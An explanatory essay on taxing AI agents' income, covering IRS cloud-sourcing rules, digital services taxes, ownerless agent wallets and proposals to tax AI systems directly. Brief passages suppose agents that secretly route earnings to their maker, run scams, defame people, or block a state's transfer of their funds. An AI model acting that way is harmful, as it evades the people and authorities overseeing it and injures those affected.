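The IRS's *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions* (2025) proposes a formula for services that give customers access to software or computers over a network. Dina's translation service probably qualifies if customers upload documents and the agent translates them on demand. The formula ignores where the customers are and where the parties sign the contract. It has three factors, each measured by the company's own costs:

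- intangible property (*I*): research spending, plus royalties and certain write-offs of purchased rights
- personnel (*P*): the pay of employees who directly run or support the service, but not of salespeople or executives
- tangible property (*T*): depreciation and rent on equipment such as servers

The US share of the income is:

(US part of *I* + US part of *P* + US part of *T*) ÷ (*I* + *P* + *T*)

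Pay counts toward the country where the employee works, and equipment toward the country where it is located. Intangible property has no physical location, so the IRS allocates it by where the company's research staff earn their pay. If half of that pay is for work in the United States, half of *I* counts toward the United States.

In an IRS example, with the amounts read in thousands of dollars, a company has $800,000 of income. It pays its research staff $160,000, half of it for work in the United States, and spends another $200,000 on research.

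| Factor | Worldwide | US part |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible property | $360,000 | $180,000 |
| Personnel | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Tangible property | $140,000 | $80,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $360,000 |

The US share is 360 ÷ 900, or 40%, so $320,000 of the income has a US source.

Now suppose an AI agent replaces all the staff who run the service, and the cost of the agent falls outside the three factors. *P* drops to zero, so the worldwide total becomes $500,000 and the US part $260,000. This raises the US share to 52% and the US-source income to $416,000. The share rises, even though the company has added nothing in the United States, because three quarters of the pay that disappeared was for work abroad.

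If the research staff are also gone, only the other $200,000 of research spending remains in *I*. The US part of that spending depends on the research staff's American pay divided by their total pay, which is zero divided by zero. The proposed regulations do not appear to provide a rule for this case, and the possible readings give very different results.

| Treatment of the $200,000 | US share | US-source income |
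|---|---|---|
| All foreign | 80 ÷ 340 = 23.5% | $188,000 |
| Left out of the formula | 80 ÷ 140 = 57.1% | $457,000 |
| All American | 280 ÷ 340 = 82.4% | $659,000 |

A more basic problem for Dina's company is that all three factors in the formula could be zero, which would leave no fraction to calculate. The company has no employees, does no research and owns no servers. It buys hosting and model access, which US rules now generally treat as services, and fees for services are neither rent nor royalties. The hosting firm's servers do not count, because the formula includes only each company's own staff and assets. The IRS recognized part of this problem when it asked for comments on whether resellers of cloud services need a special rule and on other ways to locate intangible property.

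A rule based on where the servers are would fit *Piedras Negras* and produce an answer in most cases, if the cloud firm tells its customers which country their programs run in. But it would let companies choose the source of their income by choosing a data centre.

The formula is not yet law, and it would apply only to tax years that begin on or after the date the IRS publishes a final version. The latest public step appears to be the IRS's June notice, *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions; Hearing* (2025). Until the formula is final, companies have to rely on the general rule and older cases such as *Piedras Negras*.

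The source of the profit may not matter for Dina's company. If the company qualifies for the treaty between the United States and the Netherlands, the United States cannot tax its business profits unless it has a permanent establishment there. The Cayman Islands have no such treaty, so if she had formed the company there, the United States could tax its US-source profit, provided that running an agent on American servers counts as a US business. The safe harbours for foreign traders would not protect the company.

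### Taxing profit where the customers are

Under these rules India, where all the customers are, probably cannot tax any of the $600,000. It can charge its goods and services tax on the sales, but that tax is on consumption, not profit. Supporters of a wider right to tax argue that a business profits from a country's customers, courts and payment systems whether or not it has an office there. Opponents answer that a company does not owe income tax in a country just because it exports goods there, and they see no reason to treat exported services differently.

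**Digital services taxes** avoid the treaty problem by taxing revenue instead of profit. The UK introduced one in 2020, at 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from UK users. It applies only to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue from these activities, including more than £25 million from UK users. Dina's company would be too small to owe the tax, and translation is not one of the taxed services.

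These taxes are fairly simple and hard to avoid by moving a server, but they ignore costs. A 3% tax on $1 million of revenue is $30,000, or 5% of Dina's profit. If the agent's model bill left a profit of only $20,000, the tax would be larger than the profit. The company's home country might also refuse a credit for a tax that is not an income tax. These taxes also draw trade pressure from the United States, which regards them as aimed at its companies. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. India had already begun to abolish its version, the equalisation levy.

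**A "significant economic presence" test** would still tax profit, but would base a country's right to tax on sales or users instead of an office or server. In "Global Tax Wars in the Digital Era", Georgia law professor Assaf Harpaz argues for such a test, contending that a physical presence standard is flawed when businesses can serve a market from anywhere and shift their profits (Dean Rusk International Law Center, *Georgia Law Professor Assaf Harpaz publishes article in American University Law Review*). India's domestic law already has one, with thresholds of 20 million rupees of revenue (a little over $200,000) or 300,000 users. Dina's company exceeds the revenue threshold, but the Dutch treaty's protection prevails if the company is entitled to it.

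The test suits AI agents because it does not depend on staff or equipment. American states already use a similar test for sales tax. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make sellers collect the tax even if they had no physical presence there. Sales tax is easier to apply because each sale has a price and a customer. A tax on profit also needs a rule for how much of the $600,000 the company earned in India, and existing methods rely on people and assets that the company does not have there. A small company whose agent sells in fifty countries might also have to file fifty returns. High thresholds would reduce that burden but also reduce tax revenue.

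**Article 12B of the UN Model**, added in 2021, lets the customers' country tax what they pay for "automated digital services", which are online services that need minimal human involvement from the provider. The two countries negotiate the rate, and the UN's commentary suggests 3% or 4%. The company can instead choose to pay the country's ordinary tax rate on a deemed profit, which is 30% of the company's local revenue multiplied by its profit margin.

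Dina's margin is 60%, so 30% of her deemed profit would be $180,000, and at an ordinary rate of 25% the tax would be $45,000. Paying 3% of revenue would cost her less, at $30,000. At these rates, the deemed-profit method is cheaper whenever the margin is below 40%. With a margin of 10%, for example, the tax would be $7,500. Article 12B is therefore easier on low-margin businesses than a digital services tax.

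Of the four options, Article 12B fits AI agents most naturally because it covers services that need minimal human involvement, such as translation done by software instead of a person. A company could try to avoid the article by paying someone to review each translation and arguing that human involvement was no longer minimal. The tax is also hard to collect, since a family that pays for a translated birth certificate will not withhold tax and send it to the government. The article has no effect until two countries put it in their treaty, and few have done so.

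**A UN framework convention on international tax cooperation** might change many treaties at once. Governments approved its terms of reference in December 2024 and aim to finish negotiating in 2027. They are also working on a protocol on income from cross-border services, which could settle whether a country may tax an agent's sales when there is no office, server or human representative there. Richer countries have set most of the rules through the OECD for decades, and supporters of the convention want a forum where developing countries have an equal vote. The United States left the talks in February 2025. Harpaz expects the convention to create conflict with the OECD unless it can reconcile richer and poorer countries.

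A convention binds only the countries that join. If India joined and the Netherlands did not, their existing treaty would still apply, and Dina's company could rely on it. If both joined, India might tax part of the $600,000, and the Netherlands would need to give a credit or exemption to prevent double taxation. Reuven Avi-Yonah, another tax scholar, has proposed going further by taxing AI systems themselves according to where their users are.

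## When no owner can be found

Several countries could dispute the right to tax the profit of Dina's company, but they all knew who the taxpayer was. In Case 4, the money has no identifiable owner. Suppose Emil, a US resident, launched the agent three years ago. It earns $60,000 a year in stablecoins from small online jobs, spends $40,000 on hosting and model use, and keeps the other $20,000, so its wallet now holds $60,000.

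### Four ways to lose an owner

Emil may be hiding. If he has a copy of the private key and takes money out when he wants it, he owes tax on $20,000 a year, and the only difficulty is finding him. Waiting may not help him, because the usual three-year limit on assessing more tax does not protect someone who files a fraudulent return or none at all. The maker is still the taxpayer in a more careful version that Fagan (2026) describes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, a law article on unowned software, in which the agent looks independent but secretly sends its earnings to its maker.

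Emil may instead have renounced the agent, perhaps by posting a statement that it now belongs to nobody. The statement changes nothing while he still has the key or a password that can redirect payments. If he has destroyed every means of reaching the money, he may have no income from it.

Another agent may have created this one. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a 2023 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, expected many such agents to have no owner. Fagan disagrees, and describes a company, Parent, whose software looks for gaps between existing patents. When told to make a profit, the software sets up a second business, which sells a medical program built on inventions that Parent never filed. Fagan would treat Parent as the second business's owner, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Parent would probably owe the tax too if it could take the business's money, just as Ana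 owes tax on trades she never authorised.

Finally, the record of ownership may be lost. Fagan imagines an automated newsletter that keeps collecting subscriptions after its owner's details have disappeared. It may still have an owner, such as an heir who has never heard of it. Unlike the owner of a forgotten savings account, an heir without the key cannot withdraw anything. In *North American Oil Consolidated v. Burnet* (1932), a court-appointed receiver had held the 1916 profits from disputed oil land, and the Supreme Court held that they were taxable to the company in 1917, when it received the money. By analogy, the heir would probably owe nothing until they could access the money.

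Income therefore has no present taxpayer only when no person or company can access it. This can happen if Emil has truly cut off his own access, or if nobody was left with access after another agent created this one or its records vanished.

### Who has dominion over the wallet

The standard test for income comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Glenshaw Glass Co.* (1955). Glenshaw, a bottle maker, had settled a dispute with a machinery company for about $800,000, of which $324,529.94 was punitive damages. It treated the punitive damages as a windfall and left them off its tax return. The Court held that they were income because such damages were "accessions to wealth, clearly realized, and over which the taxpayers have complete dominion".

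*Glenshaw Glass* concerned what counts as income, but dominion is also relevant to whose income it is. In *James*, the embezzlement case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated legal title as unimportant and relied on practical control. It quoted an earlier decision that taxed an extortionist because "as a practical matter, he derives readily realizable economic value from it". Emil might have legal title but lack the control that made the embezzler taxable.

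The table assumes that Emil has destroyed his copy of the key and every password that could change the agent's instructions.

| | Can withdraw the money | Can redirect it | Can stop the agent | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | No | No | No | No |
| Hosting firm | No | No | Yes | Receives fees |
| Model provider | No | No | Perhaps, by cutting off access | Receives fees |
| Stablecoin issuer | No | Only by freezing or reissuing tokens | No | Earns interest on the dollars behind the tokens |

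The hosting firm and the model provider can stop the agent, but that does not give them dominion over its money. They already owe tax on their profits from the $40,000 it pays them, so the only income without a taxpayer is the $20,000 a year that stays in the wallet.

A small change in the facts can make Emil taxable. If the agent checks a web page for new instructions and Emil can edit that page, he can direct the money to himself, so the $20,000 is probably his income each year. The same is likely true if the agent pays his rent, even if he cannot order it to pay anything else.

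If Emil has no such power or benefit, the IRS could still argue that he never stopped owning the agent, since nobody else took it. It could also argue that he chose to lock the money away, and that the father in *Horst* was taxed even though he gave up the income in advance. But the father had kept the bond, while Emil has kept nothing. The better reading is probably that nobody owes income tax on the $20,000 yet. The UK test of receipt or entitlement would likely give the same answer.

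The money may still be taxed later. A Treasury regulation taxes treasure trove in the year the finder gains undisputed possession. If a security researcher lawfully got into the wallet and kept the $60,000, she would have $60,000 of income. That balance is what remained after the agent paid its costs, so she would be taxed in a single year on roughly three years of its profit. The government would lose mainly the use of the tax money in the meantime. If nobody ever got in, it would lose the tax itself.

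### Homeless income and disputed funds

Long before AI agents existed, tax lawyers called profit without a known owner "homeless income". It usually arose in escrow accounts, where a neutral party holds money until others settle who should get it, and in funds that pay out legal settlements. In 1992 the New York State Bar Association's *Report on Escrow Accounts, Settlement Funds and Similar Arrangements* explained that, before 1986, most advisers believed nobody owed tax on such a fund's earnings until it was clear who was entitled to them. The sums could be large. The Agent Orange settlement set aside $180 million for as many as 2.9 million veterans and family members.

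Congress ended this in 1986 with a rule that is now section 468B(g) of the Code. Under the govinfo text, no law may be read to exempt "an escrow account, settlement fund, or similar fund" from current income tax. The section leaves the Treasury to decide how to tax each kind of fund. The Treasury did not propose its first rules until 1992, and the Bar Association found little sign of widespread compliance before then, because taxpayers could not tell how to comply.

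The rules closest to Case 4 date from 2006. Under the eCFR's *Disputed ownership funds*, a fund becomes a taxpayer in its own right if it meets four conditions:

- it exists to hold money or property that is subject to conflicting claims of ownership
- a court has continuing jurisdiction over it
- nobody can pay the money out to a claimant, or back to whoever put it in, without the court's approval
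- it is not a qualified settlement fund, a bankruptcy estate or, with one exception, a liquidating trust

An administrator, who may be a receiver or escrow agent, gets a taxpayer number for the fund, files its returns and pays its tax. In one official example, a dead man's wife and former wife both claim his $1 million life insurance, so the insurer pays the money into court. The fund owes tax on the $12,000 of interest it earns, but not on the $1 million. In another example, a receiver manages a rental property while two people dispute who owns it. That fund pays tax like an ordinary corporation, because renting out property is not a passive investment under these rules.

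Emil's agent fails the first three conditions because nobody claims the wallet, no court supervises it, and the agent spends from it without asking anyone. A demand from the IRS would not create the required dispute over ownership. In an example from the regulations, a bond that a company posts while it appeals a tax bill does not qualify because the dispute is over the debt, not over who owns the bond.

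The wallet could qualify later if, for example, Emil's former business partner also claimed it and a court appointed a receiver who gained control of the key and kept the agent working. The fund would then pay 21% of each year's $20,000 profit, or $4,200. The $60,000 already in the wallet would not be the fund's income, so whoever won the case would have to pay any tax on it.

The IRS might also argue that the wallet is a "similar fund" even if no court is involved. The Bar Association thought Congress had given the Treasury very broad discretion over how to tax such funds. But escrow accounts and settlement funds hold money for people who will eventually receive it, and Emil's agent isn't saving for anyone. Even if the Treasury wrote a regulation for such wallets, a person would have to serve as administrator.

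Section 6867 of the Code is a more promising model. It applies when an individual physically possesses more than $10,000 in cash but neither claims it nor identifies an owner who will. The IRS may presume that the cash is one person's income for that year, tax it at the top rate, and collect from the cash itself, with an adjustment if the true owner appears. But no individual physically possesses a wallet that only software can open, and Congress wrote the rule decades before stablecoins existed. If Congress extended the rule to stablecoins, the tax on $60,000 at today's 37% rate would be $22,200.

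### Unclaimed property

American states also take charge of property whose owners have disappeared, such as old bank balances and uncashed pay cheques. *Who Stole My Bitcoin?!* (Arntsen, 2021) describes the state as a custodian until the true owner reappears. According to *The Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act (2016)*, the Uniform Law Commission's summary of its model statute, every state has an unclaimed property law, which applies to people and organisations that hold property for others or owe them money. The model statute itself, the *Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act* (2016), defines the "apparent owner" as the person named in the holder's records.

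An agent's own wallet normally has neither a holder nor an apparent owner, because the agent is not a person who could hold the tokens for Emil, and the blockchain's records contain only an address.

The result changes if the money is in an account at an exchange. The exchange is then the holder, and the apparent owner is whoever opened the account. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to hand over to the state digital assets left unclaimed for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Provides for Escheating of Digital Financial Assets* (2025). Orrick (2025) reports that activity on the account must reasonably demonstrate the owner's awareness of the property. An agent's trades, even daily ones, do not show that Emil remembers it.

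Some wallets need two or more keys, and the exchange may have only one. According to KPMG (2026), the exchange must then try to obtain the missing keys within 60 days and, if it fails, keep the asset until a transfer is possible. An agent that has the other key could therefore block the transfer indefinitely.

If the exchange has no address for the owner, the state where the exchange is incorporated may take the property, under the priority rules that JD Supra summarises. The state holds the whole balance for Emil or his heirs and keeps none of it as tax. Under English law, by contrast, the Crown becomes the owner of whatever a dissolved company leaves behind. That would include its agent's wallet, although the Crown would still need the key to access it.

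### Whether it pays to disown an agent

In his column, Cowen considers what would happen if governments left these gaps open. He compares untaxed agents to honeybees, which also work without filing tax returns. He predicts that untaxed agents would undercut taxed workers, and that people would renounce their agents to avoid tax while still enjoying what the agents do for them.

The figures from Case 4 illustrate the first problem. A company with the same revenue and costs as Emil's agent would owe 21% of its $20,000 profit, or $4,200, in tax. The agent could cut its prices by 7% and still keep as much as the company does after tax. Using the same method as for Ana, a human freelancer with $60,000 in fees and no costs would owe about $12,000 in federal tax, so the agent's advantage over people is larger.

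Most of the agent's advantage comes from having no owner who wants a profit, rather than from not paying tax. It could cut its prices by a third and still cover its costs. A tax on profit would not prevent those price cuts, because there would be no profit to tax.

The second problem depends on what Emil gets back. If he gets nothing, he is worse off, because he has given up $20,000 a year to avoid at most $7,400 of income tax. Cowen says the agent would repay him in services, such as answering his email or running his software. But an owner already gets those services tax-free. If Ana's agent plans her holiday, she has no income from it, just as she has none from cooking her own dinner.

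Renouncing the agent helps Emil only if the agent earns money from strangers and spends it on serving him better. An owner would normally owe tax on that money before spending it on private comforts. The IRS could argue that Emil still benefits from the earnings and so owes the tax, but it might never notice and would struggle to value the benefit. Cowen makes a related point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The more reliably an agent follows its maker's original wishes, the less the maker needs a key to control it.

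Cowen also suggests that people could deduct the cost of an agent they then disown. That would be risky for Emil, because to deduct the cost he would have to show that he built the agent for his business, which is good evidence that he expected to benefit from it.

### Why an unowned agent should pay anything

Cowen assumes that somebody ought to pay. Stephanie Hoffer, then a law professor at Ohio State University, used the same kind of agent to examine why governments tax anyone's income. In her 2020 essay "Tax Theory and Feral AI", which she summarises in *What If Tax Law's Future Is Now?*, she imagines a non-sentient AI that earns money and has no owner. Income tax law and its philosophy are built around humans, and she hopes a non-human earner will expose assumptions that usually go unnoticed.

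One such assumption concerns living costs. Emil cannot deduct his food and rent, although the standard deduction gives him a rough allowance for them. If his agent were a taxpayer running a business, it could deduct all $40,000 it spends to stay in operation.

Two common justifications for income tax lead to different answers in Case 4. If people owe tax in return for what the government provides, the agent should probably pay a little. It depends on a stable currency and laws that protect the servers it runs on. But it does not use schools, hospitals or pensions, and it cannot sue a customer who refuses to pay. Its suppliers also pay tax, which covers some of the public services it uses through them.

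If the aim is instead to raise money where losing it does the least harm, the agent should pay far more. A non-sentient program does not suffer when its balance falls, so the government could take almost all of the $20,000. But as Cowen points out, an agent that pays too much tax has less to invest in improving itself, so it may earn less for the government to tax later.

The welfare argument seems the stronger of the two, because money in a wallet that no human can open does little good unless the agent spends it on something useful. This supports taking the money, but the agent need not be the taxpayer, since the government could get much the same result by assigning the money an owner.

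### Finders, keepers and bounties

Fagan takes that approach, using two old rules of property law. Accession gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected to it, as interest belongs to the owner of the savings. First possession gives an unowned thing, such as a wild animal, to whoever takes control of it first. He would apply accession to agents with a traceable originator and first possession to most of the others.

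If investigators can trace the agent to Emil, accession makes it his, whatever he has announced. That would largely remove the incentive that worries Cowen. But Emil could own the agent without having dominion over its money. If he really cannot open the wallet, existing law may not tax him, and a new rule taxing him would make him pay from his other income. That seems fair if he destroyed the key to avoid tax, but it is much harsher on someone whose agent created another agent by accident.

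If the originator cannot be traced, Fagan would assign ownership based on where the agent runs. A firm with exclusive use of a private server would own an agent found there, since the agent probably came from inside the firm. On a large cloud service, the owner would be the first person to gain decrypted access to the agent and take custody of it. Fagan would not make the cloud company the owner, because it did nothing to attract the agent and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it.

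That reasoning suits property law better than tax. A tax authority wants an owner it can find and that can pay, and the cloud company meets both conditions. But treating the company as the owner would also make it responsible for whatever the agent did. The company would then probably shut down any agent whose customer it could not identify, which some governments might welcome.

First possession also gives people a reason to seize agents that already have owners. To an outsider, an agent that nobody owns looks the same as one whose owner values privacy. Ana's agent may have a wallet without her name on it, and a hacker who breaks in could claim to have found the agent abandoned. Fagan notes that laws against hacking would have to change before anyone could capture an agent legally. If those laws changed, Ana would have to prove her ownership against someone who already had her money.

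Fagan gives the example of an agent that would be worth $100 to its maker and costs $91 to build. A maker who ignores the risk of losing the agent will build it, but one who sees a 10% risk will value it at $90 and give up. Fagan uses this example to argue that accidental losses do not discourage people from building agents, because makers hardly expect them. If strangers could profit by hunting for agents that looked lost, makers would expect losses and be discouraged.

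A waiting period would reduce the danger. The finder could report the agent to a court, which would hold the wallet, publish its address and give owners time to claim it. If the finder and an alleged owner both claimed the wallet, it might qualify as a disputed ownership fund, in which case its profit would have a taxpayer during the dispute.

When taking custody of an agent would cost more than it is worth, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties. If a wallet holds $3,000 and capturing the agent costs $10,000, the bounty would have to exceed $7,000. The government would be unlikely to recover that in tax, so the payment makes sense mainly for agents that do damage, such as those that run scams. Bounties can also encourage people to produce more of what they are paid to catch. Because launching an agent is cheap, someone could release a hundred and then turn them in. Fagan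 sees no advantage in simply declaring the government the owner, because the government gains nothing until somebody has secured the agent.

### Making someone pay

To collect a tax, the IRS normally assesses it against a named person, demands payment, and then levies on that person's property, for example by ordering a bank to hand over the money in an account. If Emil is merely hiding, the IRS's main task is to find out who he is. With a court's permission, it can issue a "John Doe" summons for records about taxpayers it cannot yet identify. It used one against the exchange Coinbase, and in 2017 a federal court ordered the company to hand over records on more than 13,000 customers. If Emil ever sold the agent's tokens through an exchange, the exchange's records may identify him.

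If no taxpayer exists, the IRS has nobody to assess and so no basis for an ordinary levy. Several companies could still stop the agent or hold its money.

The hosting firm can switch the agent off, but it cannot spend from the wallet. If the only copy of the key is on the firm's server, deleting the agent locks up the $60,000 for good. A court that wants the money should therefore order the firm to preserve the server before anyone shuts it down. If the agent has paid $10,000 in advance for hosting, the firm may also owe a refund for the unused part, which can be pursued because the firm has a name and address.

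Customers could withhold tax before the money reaches the wallet. If all of them applied backup withholding, they would send the IRS $14,400 of the agent's $60,000 revenue, equal to 72% of its profit. But Emil's agent does small jobs, so few of its customers are likely to pay it enough to be required to withhold.

An exchange can freeze an account and usually knows who opened it. But it has no power over tokens in the agent's own wallet, and an agent whose suppliers accept stablecoins may never need to sell its stablecoins for dollars.

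The issuers of those stablecoins have the most direct power. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can freeze tokens at an address without knowing its private key. Tether can also cancel frozen tokens and issue replacements to another address. The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law of July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to have the technical means to freeze, seize or cancel tokens under a lawful order. It takes effect by January 2027.

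The government could therefore take the $60,000 without opening the wallet, but it would still need a legal ground for the order. In civil forfeiture, it can sue the property itself without identifying the owner, but it generally has to connect the property to a crime, and selling small online jobs is not one. Congress could instead extend the rule for unexplained cash, so that an issuer would freeze the tokens, the IRS would publish a notice, and the government would take its share if nobody came forward. This would sometimes freeze the money of honest owners who missed the notice. It would also give unowned agents a reason to keep their savings in bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

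## Proposals to make the AI system the taxpayer

Nobody appears to owe income tax on the $20,000 a year that Emil's agent saves, because no person controls the money. Several tax scholars would make the AI system itself a taxpayer. Legislatures did something similar with companies when they recognised them as legal persons and then taxed their profits. The proposals differ mainly in what an AI system must have before it owes tax: money of its own, freedom from human control, or only behaviour that its owner cannot predict. The last test would cover chatbots already in wide use.

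### Money of its own

Tax systems commonly aim to charge people according to their ability to pay, and software that owns nothing has no such ability. Oberson (2017), in *Taxing Robots?*, argued that giving robots legal personality might lead to an "electronic ability to pay". The owner or employer would owe the tax at first, and the robot would owe it later, once the technology allowed.

Nine years later, Oberson, a Swiss tax lawyer, still puts AI at the first stage. In his lecture slides, *Taxer l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), he writes that AI has no financial capacity yet but might acquire one, perhaps based on its ability to control funds. Until then, he would tax companies for using AI.

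Control of funds would be a poor test by itself. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop, could spend $100,000 with a corporate card, but the money did not belong to Luna. CDBF's *Taxing artificial intelligence*, a Swiss commentary, sets out the same two stages with stricter conditions. An AI system would need autonomy, assets separate from anyone else's, a means of identification, and human control.

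Ana's design agent fails these conditions because it spends from her account. Emil's agent is autonomous and has a wallet that nobody else can open, but it also fails because no human controls it and it has no official identification. The conditions therefore exclude the only case where nobody else owes the tax.

Oberson would tax either the system's income or the money it takes in. A tax on receipts would be easy to collect, since CDBF suggests that software could deduct it automatically from each transaction. But the tax could exceed the system's profit. If a trading agent sold $1 million of tokens in a year for a total gain of $5,000, a 1% tax on its receipts would be $10,000.

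Joachim Englisch, quoted in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence and Robots* (Chand, Kostić and Reis, 2020), objects to the idea of an electronic ability to pay. He argues that a robot has no needs and no spending of its own to cut back, so somebody else always bears the tax, most likely the owner. Oberson could reply that companies have no needs either, and that he has in mind an "objective" capacity like theirs. That is a fair answer on needs, but it doesn't settle who bears the tax.

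### No human in control

*Spiritus Ex Machina* (Carvalho, 2019) would give autonomous AI systems personality and residence for tax purposes. It defines such a system as one that can do tasks associated with human intelligence, has full managerial power over its own actions and resources, and is not under direct or indirect human control. Humans may still be able to contain it, for example by shutting it down.

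Under Carvalho's test, a person controls an AI system if they benefit financially from it, own its assets and intellectual property, and can stop it. Ana meets all three conditions. Emil can neither benefit from his agent nor stop it, and the hosting firm can stop it but only contains it. The test is harder to apply to a deployer who owns the code and can switch it off but has irrevocably given all the profit to charity. Chand and colleagues think Carvalho's subjective terms could create substantial uncertainty, and cases like this one support their view.

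Carvalho warns of "disappearing income" and "powerlessness to tax", and Emil's agent could illustrate both. If the agent were a taxpayer, the IRS could assess the tax against it and would have a legal basis to collect from its property. The IRS could then ask the stablecoin issuer to freeze the tokens without connecting them to a crime. This is an advantage over existing law, although Fagan's plan to assign unowned agents to human owners would also give the IRS someone to assess.

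If an autonomous system paid tax at 21% and its owner would otherwise pay 37%, the owner would have a reason to claim to have lost control of it. A tax authority can rarely prove that nobody has a spare copy of a key. Taxing the system at a rate at least as high as the top rate for individuals would remove most of that incentive.

### An owner who cannot predict it

The most detailed proposal comes from Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025), in *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*. They adopt most of Carvalho's definition but reject his test of control, because it would exclude ChatGPT on the grounds that a company owns it. They call an AI system autonomous if it learns from its own experience, so that neither its programmers nor its owner can "dictate, replicate, or predict" what it will do.

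This definition covers far more systems, but its limits are unclear. Developers often release language models in fixed versions that do not learn after release. Their answers may still be unpredictable, so these models meet the definition's unpredictability requirement more easily than its learning requirement. It is also unclear whether the taxpayer in Ana's case would be the provider's model or the agent she built on it. If it is the agent, every freelancer with a similar set-up might have to create a separate taxpayer.

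Avi-Yonah and colleagues would give AI systems a limited legal personhood modelled on that of companies. American business corporations gained their legal powers gradually. In the early United States they could own land and make contracts, but at various points in the nineteenth century they could not commit crimes, be liable for injuries or own other corporations. The law could likewise make an AI system a person for tax and perhaps a few other purposes, without giving it every right a human has.

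Personhood of this kind is meant to serve people. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) traces the fully separate corporation to fourteenth-century Bologna, where the university's scholars feared that the Black Death would kill the whole faculty at once. They wanted the university to outlive them without falling into the hands of the Pope or the emperor.

The next part of the plan separates the AI system from its owner's other business. The owner would be strictly liable for everything the system does, even if the owner had taken all reasonable care. It could avoid this liability by putting the system in a shell, an entity with no other assets. Avi-Yonah expects every AI company to choose the shell, as companies did when they moved their asbestos businesses into separate corporations to limit their liability. The tax would then fall on the AI system inside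 the shell. Alternatively, the law could require the shell.

### A tax rate based on harm

The tax rate would rise with the harm the system causes. Avi-Yonah and colleagues use two main examples, false statements that damage someone's reputation and copyright infringement. An index could measure the percentage of a system's answers that are invented, or how much copyrighted work it uses. The owner would calculate the index at first, and the IRS would audit it. Avi-Yonah and colleagues compare the index to the ratings investors use to judge companies' environmental and social records.

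Some proponents prefer a tax to lawsuits because lawsuits are slow and expensive. Google's dispute with authors over its scanning of books took ten years, and few newspapers can afford to sue an AI company as the New York Times has. They also prefer a tax to the European Union's approach of sorting AI into risk classes and banning the riskiest, because a tax based on a score can change as the technology does.

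An income tax is an odd way to charge for harm, however. Avi-Yonah's own examples of taxes that change behaviour include those on gasoline and cigarettes, which a buyer pays on each gallon or pack. Under his proposal, two chatbots that each defame 1,000 people would owe very different amounts if one made $10 million in profit and the other made $10,000. A chatbot that ran at a loss would owe nothing. A charge for each measured harm would avoid this and would not require calculating profit.

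Each country would tax the system based on its users there, even if the money comes from advertisers elsewhere. If Dina's translation agent qualified, India could tax the whole $600,000 profit, though it can probably tax none of it today. At 20%, the tax would be $120,000. To determine where users are, Avi-Yonah and colleagues would use rules that the OECD has already drafted for digital companies.

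The proposal to allocate the tax by user location rests partly on the need to protect users, but the victims in its two main examples are often other people. If users in India ask a chatbot about a politician in Kenya and it falsely says the politician committed a crime, India gets the tax even though the victim is in Kenya. User location also fails as a test when the customer is another agent paying from an anonymous wallet.

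### The $90 licence fee

Suppose a shell earns $100 from an AI system and has no costs. The tax rate is 40% if the system has a bad harm score and 5% if it has a good one. If the owner charges the shell a $90 licence fee, only $10 is left to tax.

| | Tax with a bad score | Tax with a good score | Saved by improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence fee | $40 | $5 | $35 |
| $90 licence fee | $4 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

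If it costs $10 to make the system less harmful, the improvement pays for itself in the first row but not in the second. The owner still pays ordinary corporate tax of $18.90 on the $90 fee, but that amount does not depend on the harm score. The fee therefore defeats the purpose of the tax even if the owner pays a lot of other tax.

Avi-Yonah and colleagues do not propose any rule on payments from the shell to its owner. At least four would be necessary:

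- The fee must be no higher than an unrelated company would pay. The United States already has a rule of this kind, in section 482 of the Code.
- The shell must own everything the system needs to earn its income, including the model's trained weights, the brand and the customer contracts, so that the owner has little left to license.
- For the AI tax, the shell may deduct payments to its owner or the owner's other companies only up to what they paid outsiders to provide the service.
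- Whatever users pay for the AI system counts as the shell's revenue, even if they pay the owner.

The first rule is weak because a fee of $90 might be reasonable. If the owner built the system and the shell has no staff, an unrelated company in the shell's position might accept a tenth of the revenue. The second rule helps, but the owner could sell the system to the shell on credit and collect interest instead of a licence fee.

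The third rule is the most important. If $30 of the fee covers computing that the owner buys from an outside data centre, the shell deducts $30 and pays the AI tax on $70. The tax is $28 with a bad score and $3.50 with a good one, so the $10 improvement is again worth making. The fourth rule is necessary because the owner could otherwise collect the $100 itself and pay the shell $10 for its services, with no licence fee. This rule would be hard to apply to a search engine or a word processor that includes an AI assistant, since users pay one price, or none, for the whole product.

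A simpler solution is to tax gross revenue, which Chand and colleagues say Oberson favours. The licence fee would then not reduce the tax. But if the shell had paid $70 to outside suppliers, a 40% tax on its $100 of revenue would be $40, more than its $30 profit.

### Who bears the tax, and how often

Avi-Yonah accepts that the money for the tax ultimately comes from the owner's shareholders. This suits his purpose, because a tax meant to make a company reduce harm works only if people who can change the system lose money when they fail to do so. The shareholders may pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices, especially if rival systems have equally bad scores.

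The same profit could be taxed several times. Suppose again that the profit is $100 and there is no licence fee. The shell's American parent pays out everything that remains, and its shareholders owe 15% on dividends.

| | Total tax with a good score | Total tax with a bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 21% corporate tax, no AI tax | $32.85 | $32.85 |
| AI tax, then corporate tax on the rest | $36.21 | $59.71 |
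| AI tax instead of corporate tax | $19.25 | $49.00 |

Avi-Yonah and colleagues do not say which of the last two versions they intend. Under the third row, a company with a good score would owe $13.60 less tax than a company that uses no AI, which is hard to defend. That version would also attract people like Ana, whose tax would fall from $14,343 to $3,500 if her agent owed 5% on her $70,000 profit and she owed nothing on what it paid her. The second row fits the proposal's aims better. Avi-Yonah and colleagues write that the ideal tax would raise nothing once the harm was gone, which makes sense only if ordinary taxes continue alongside it.

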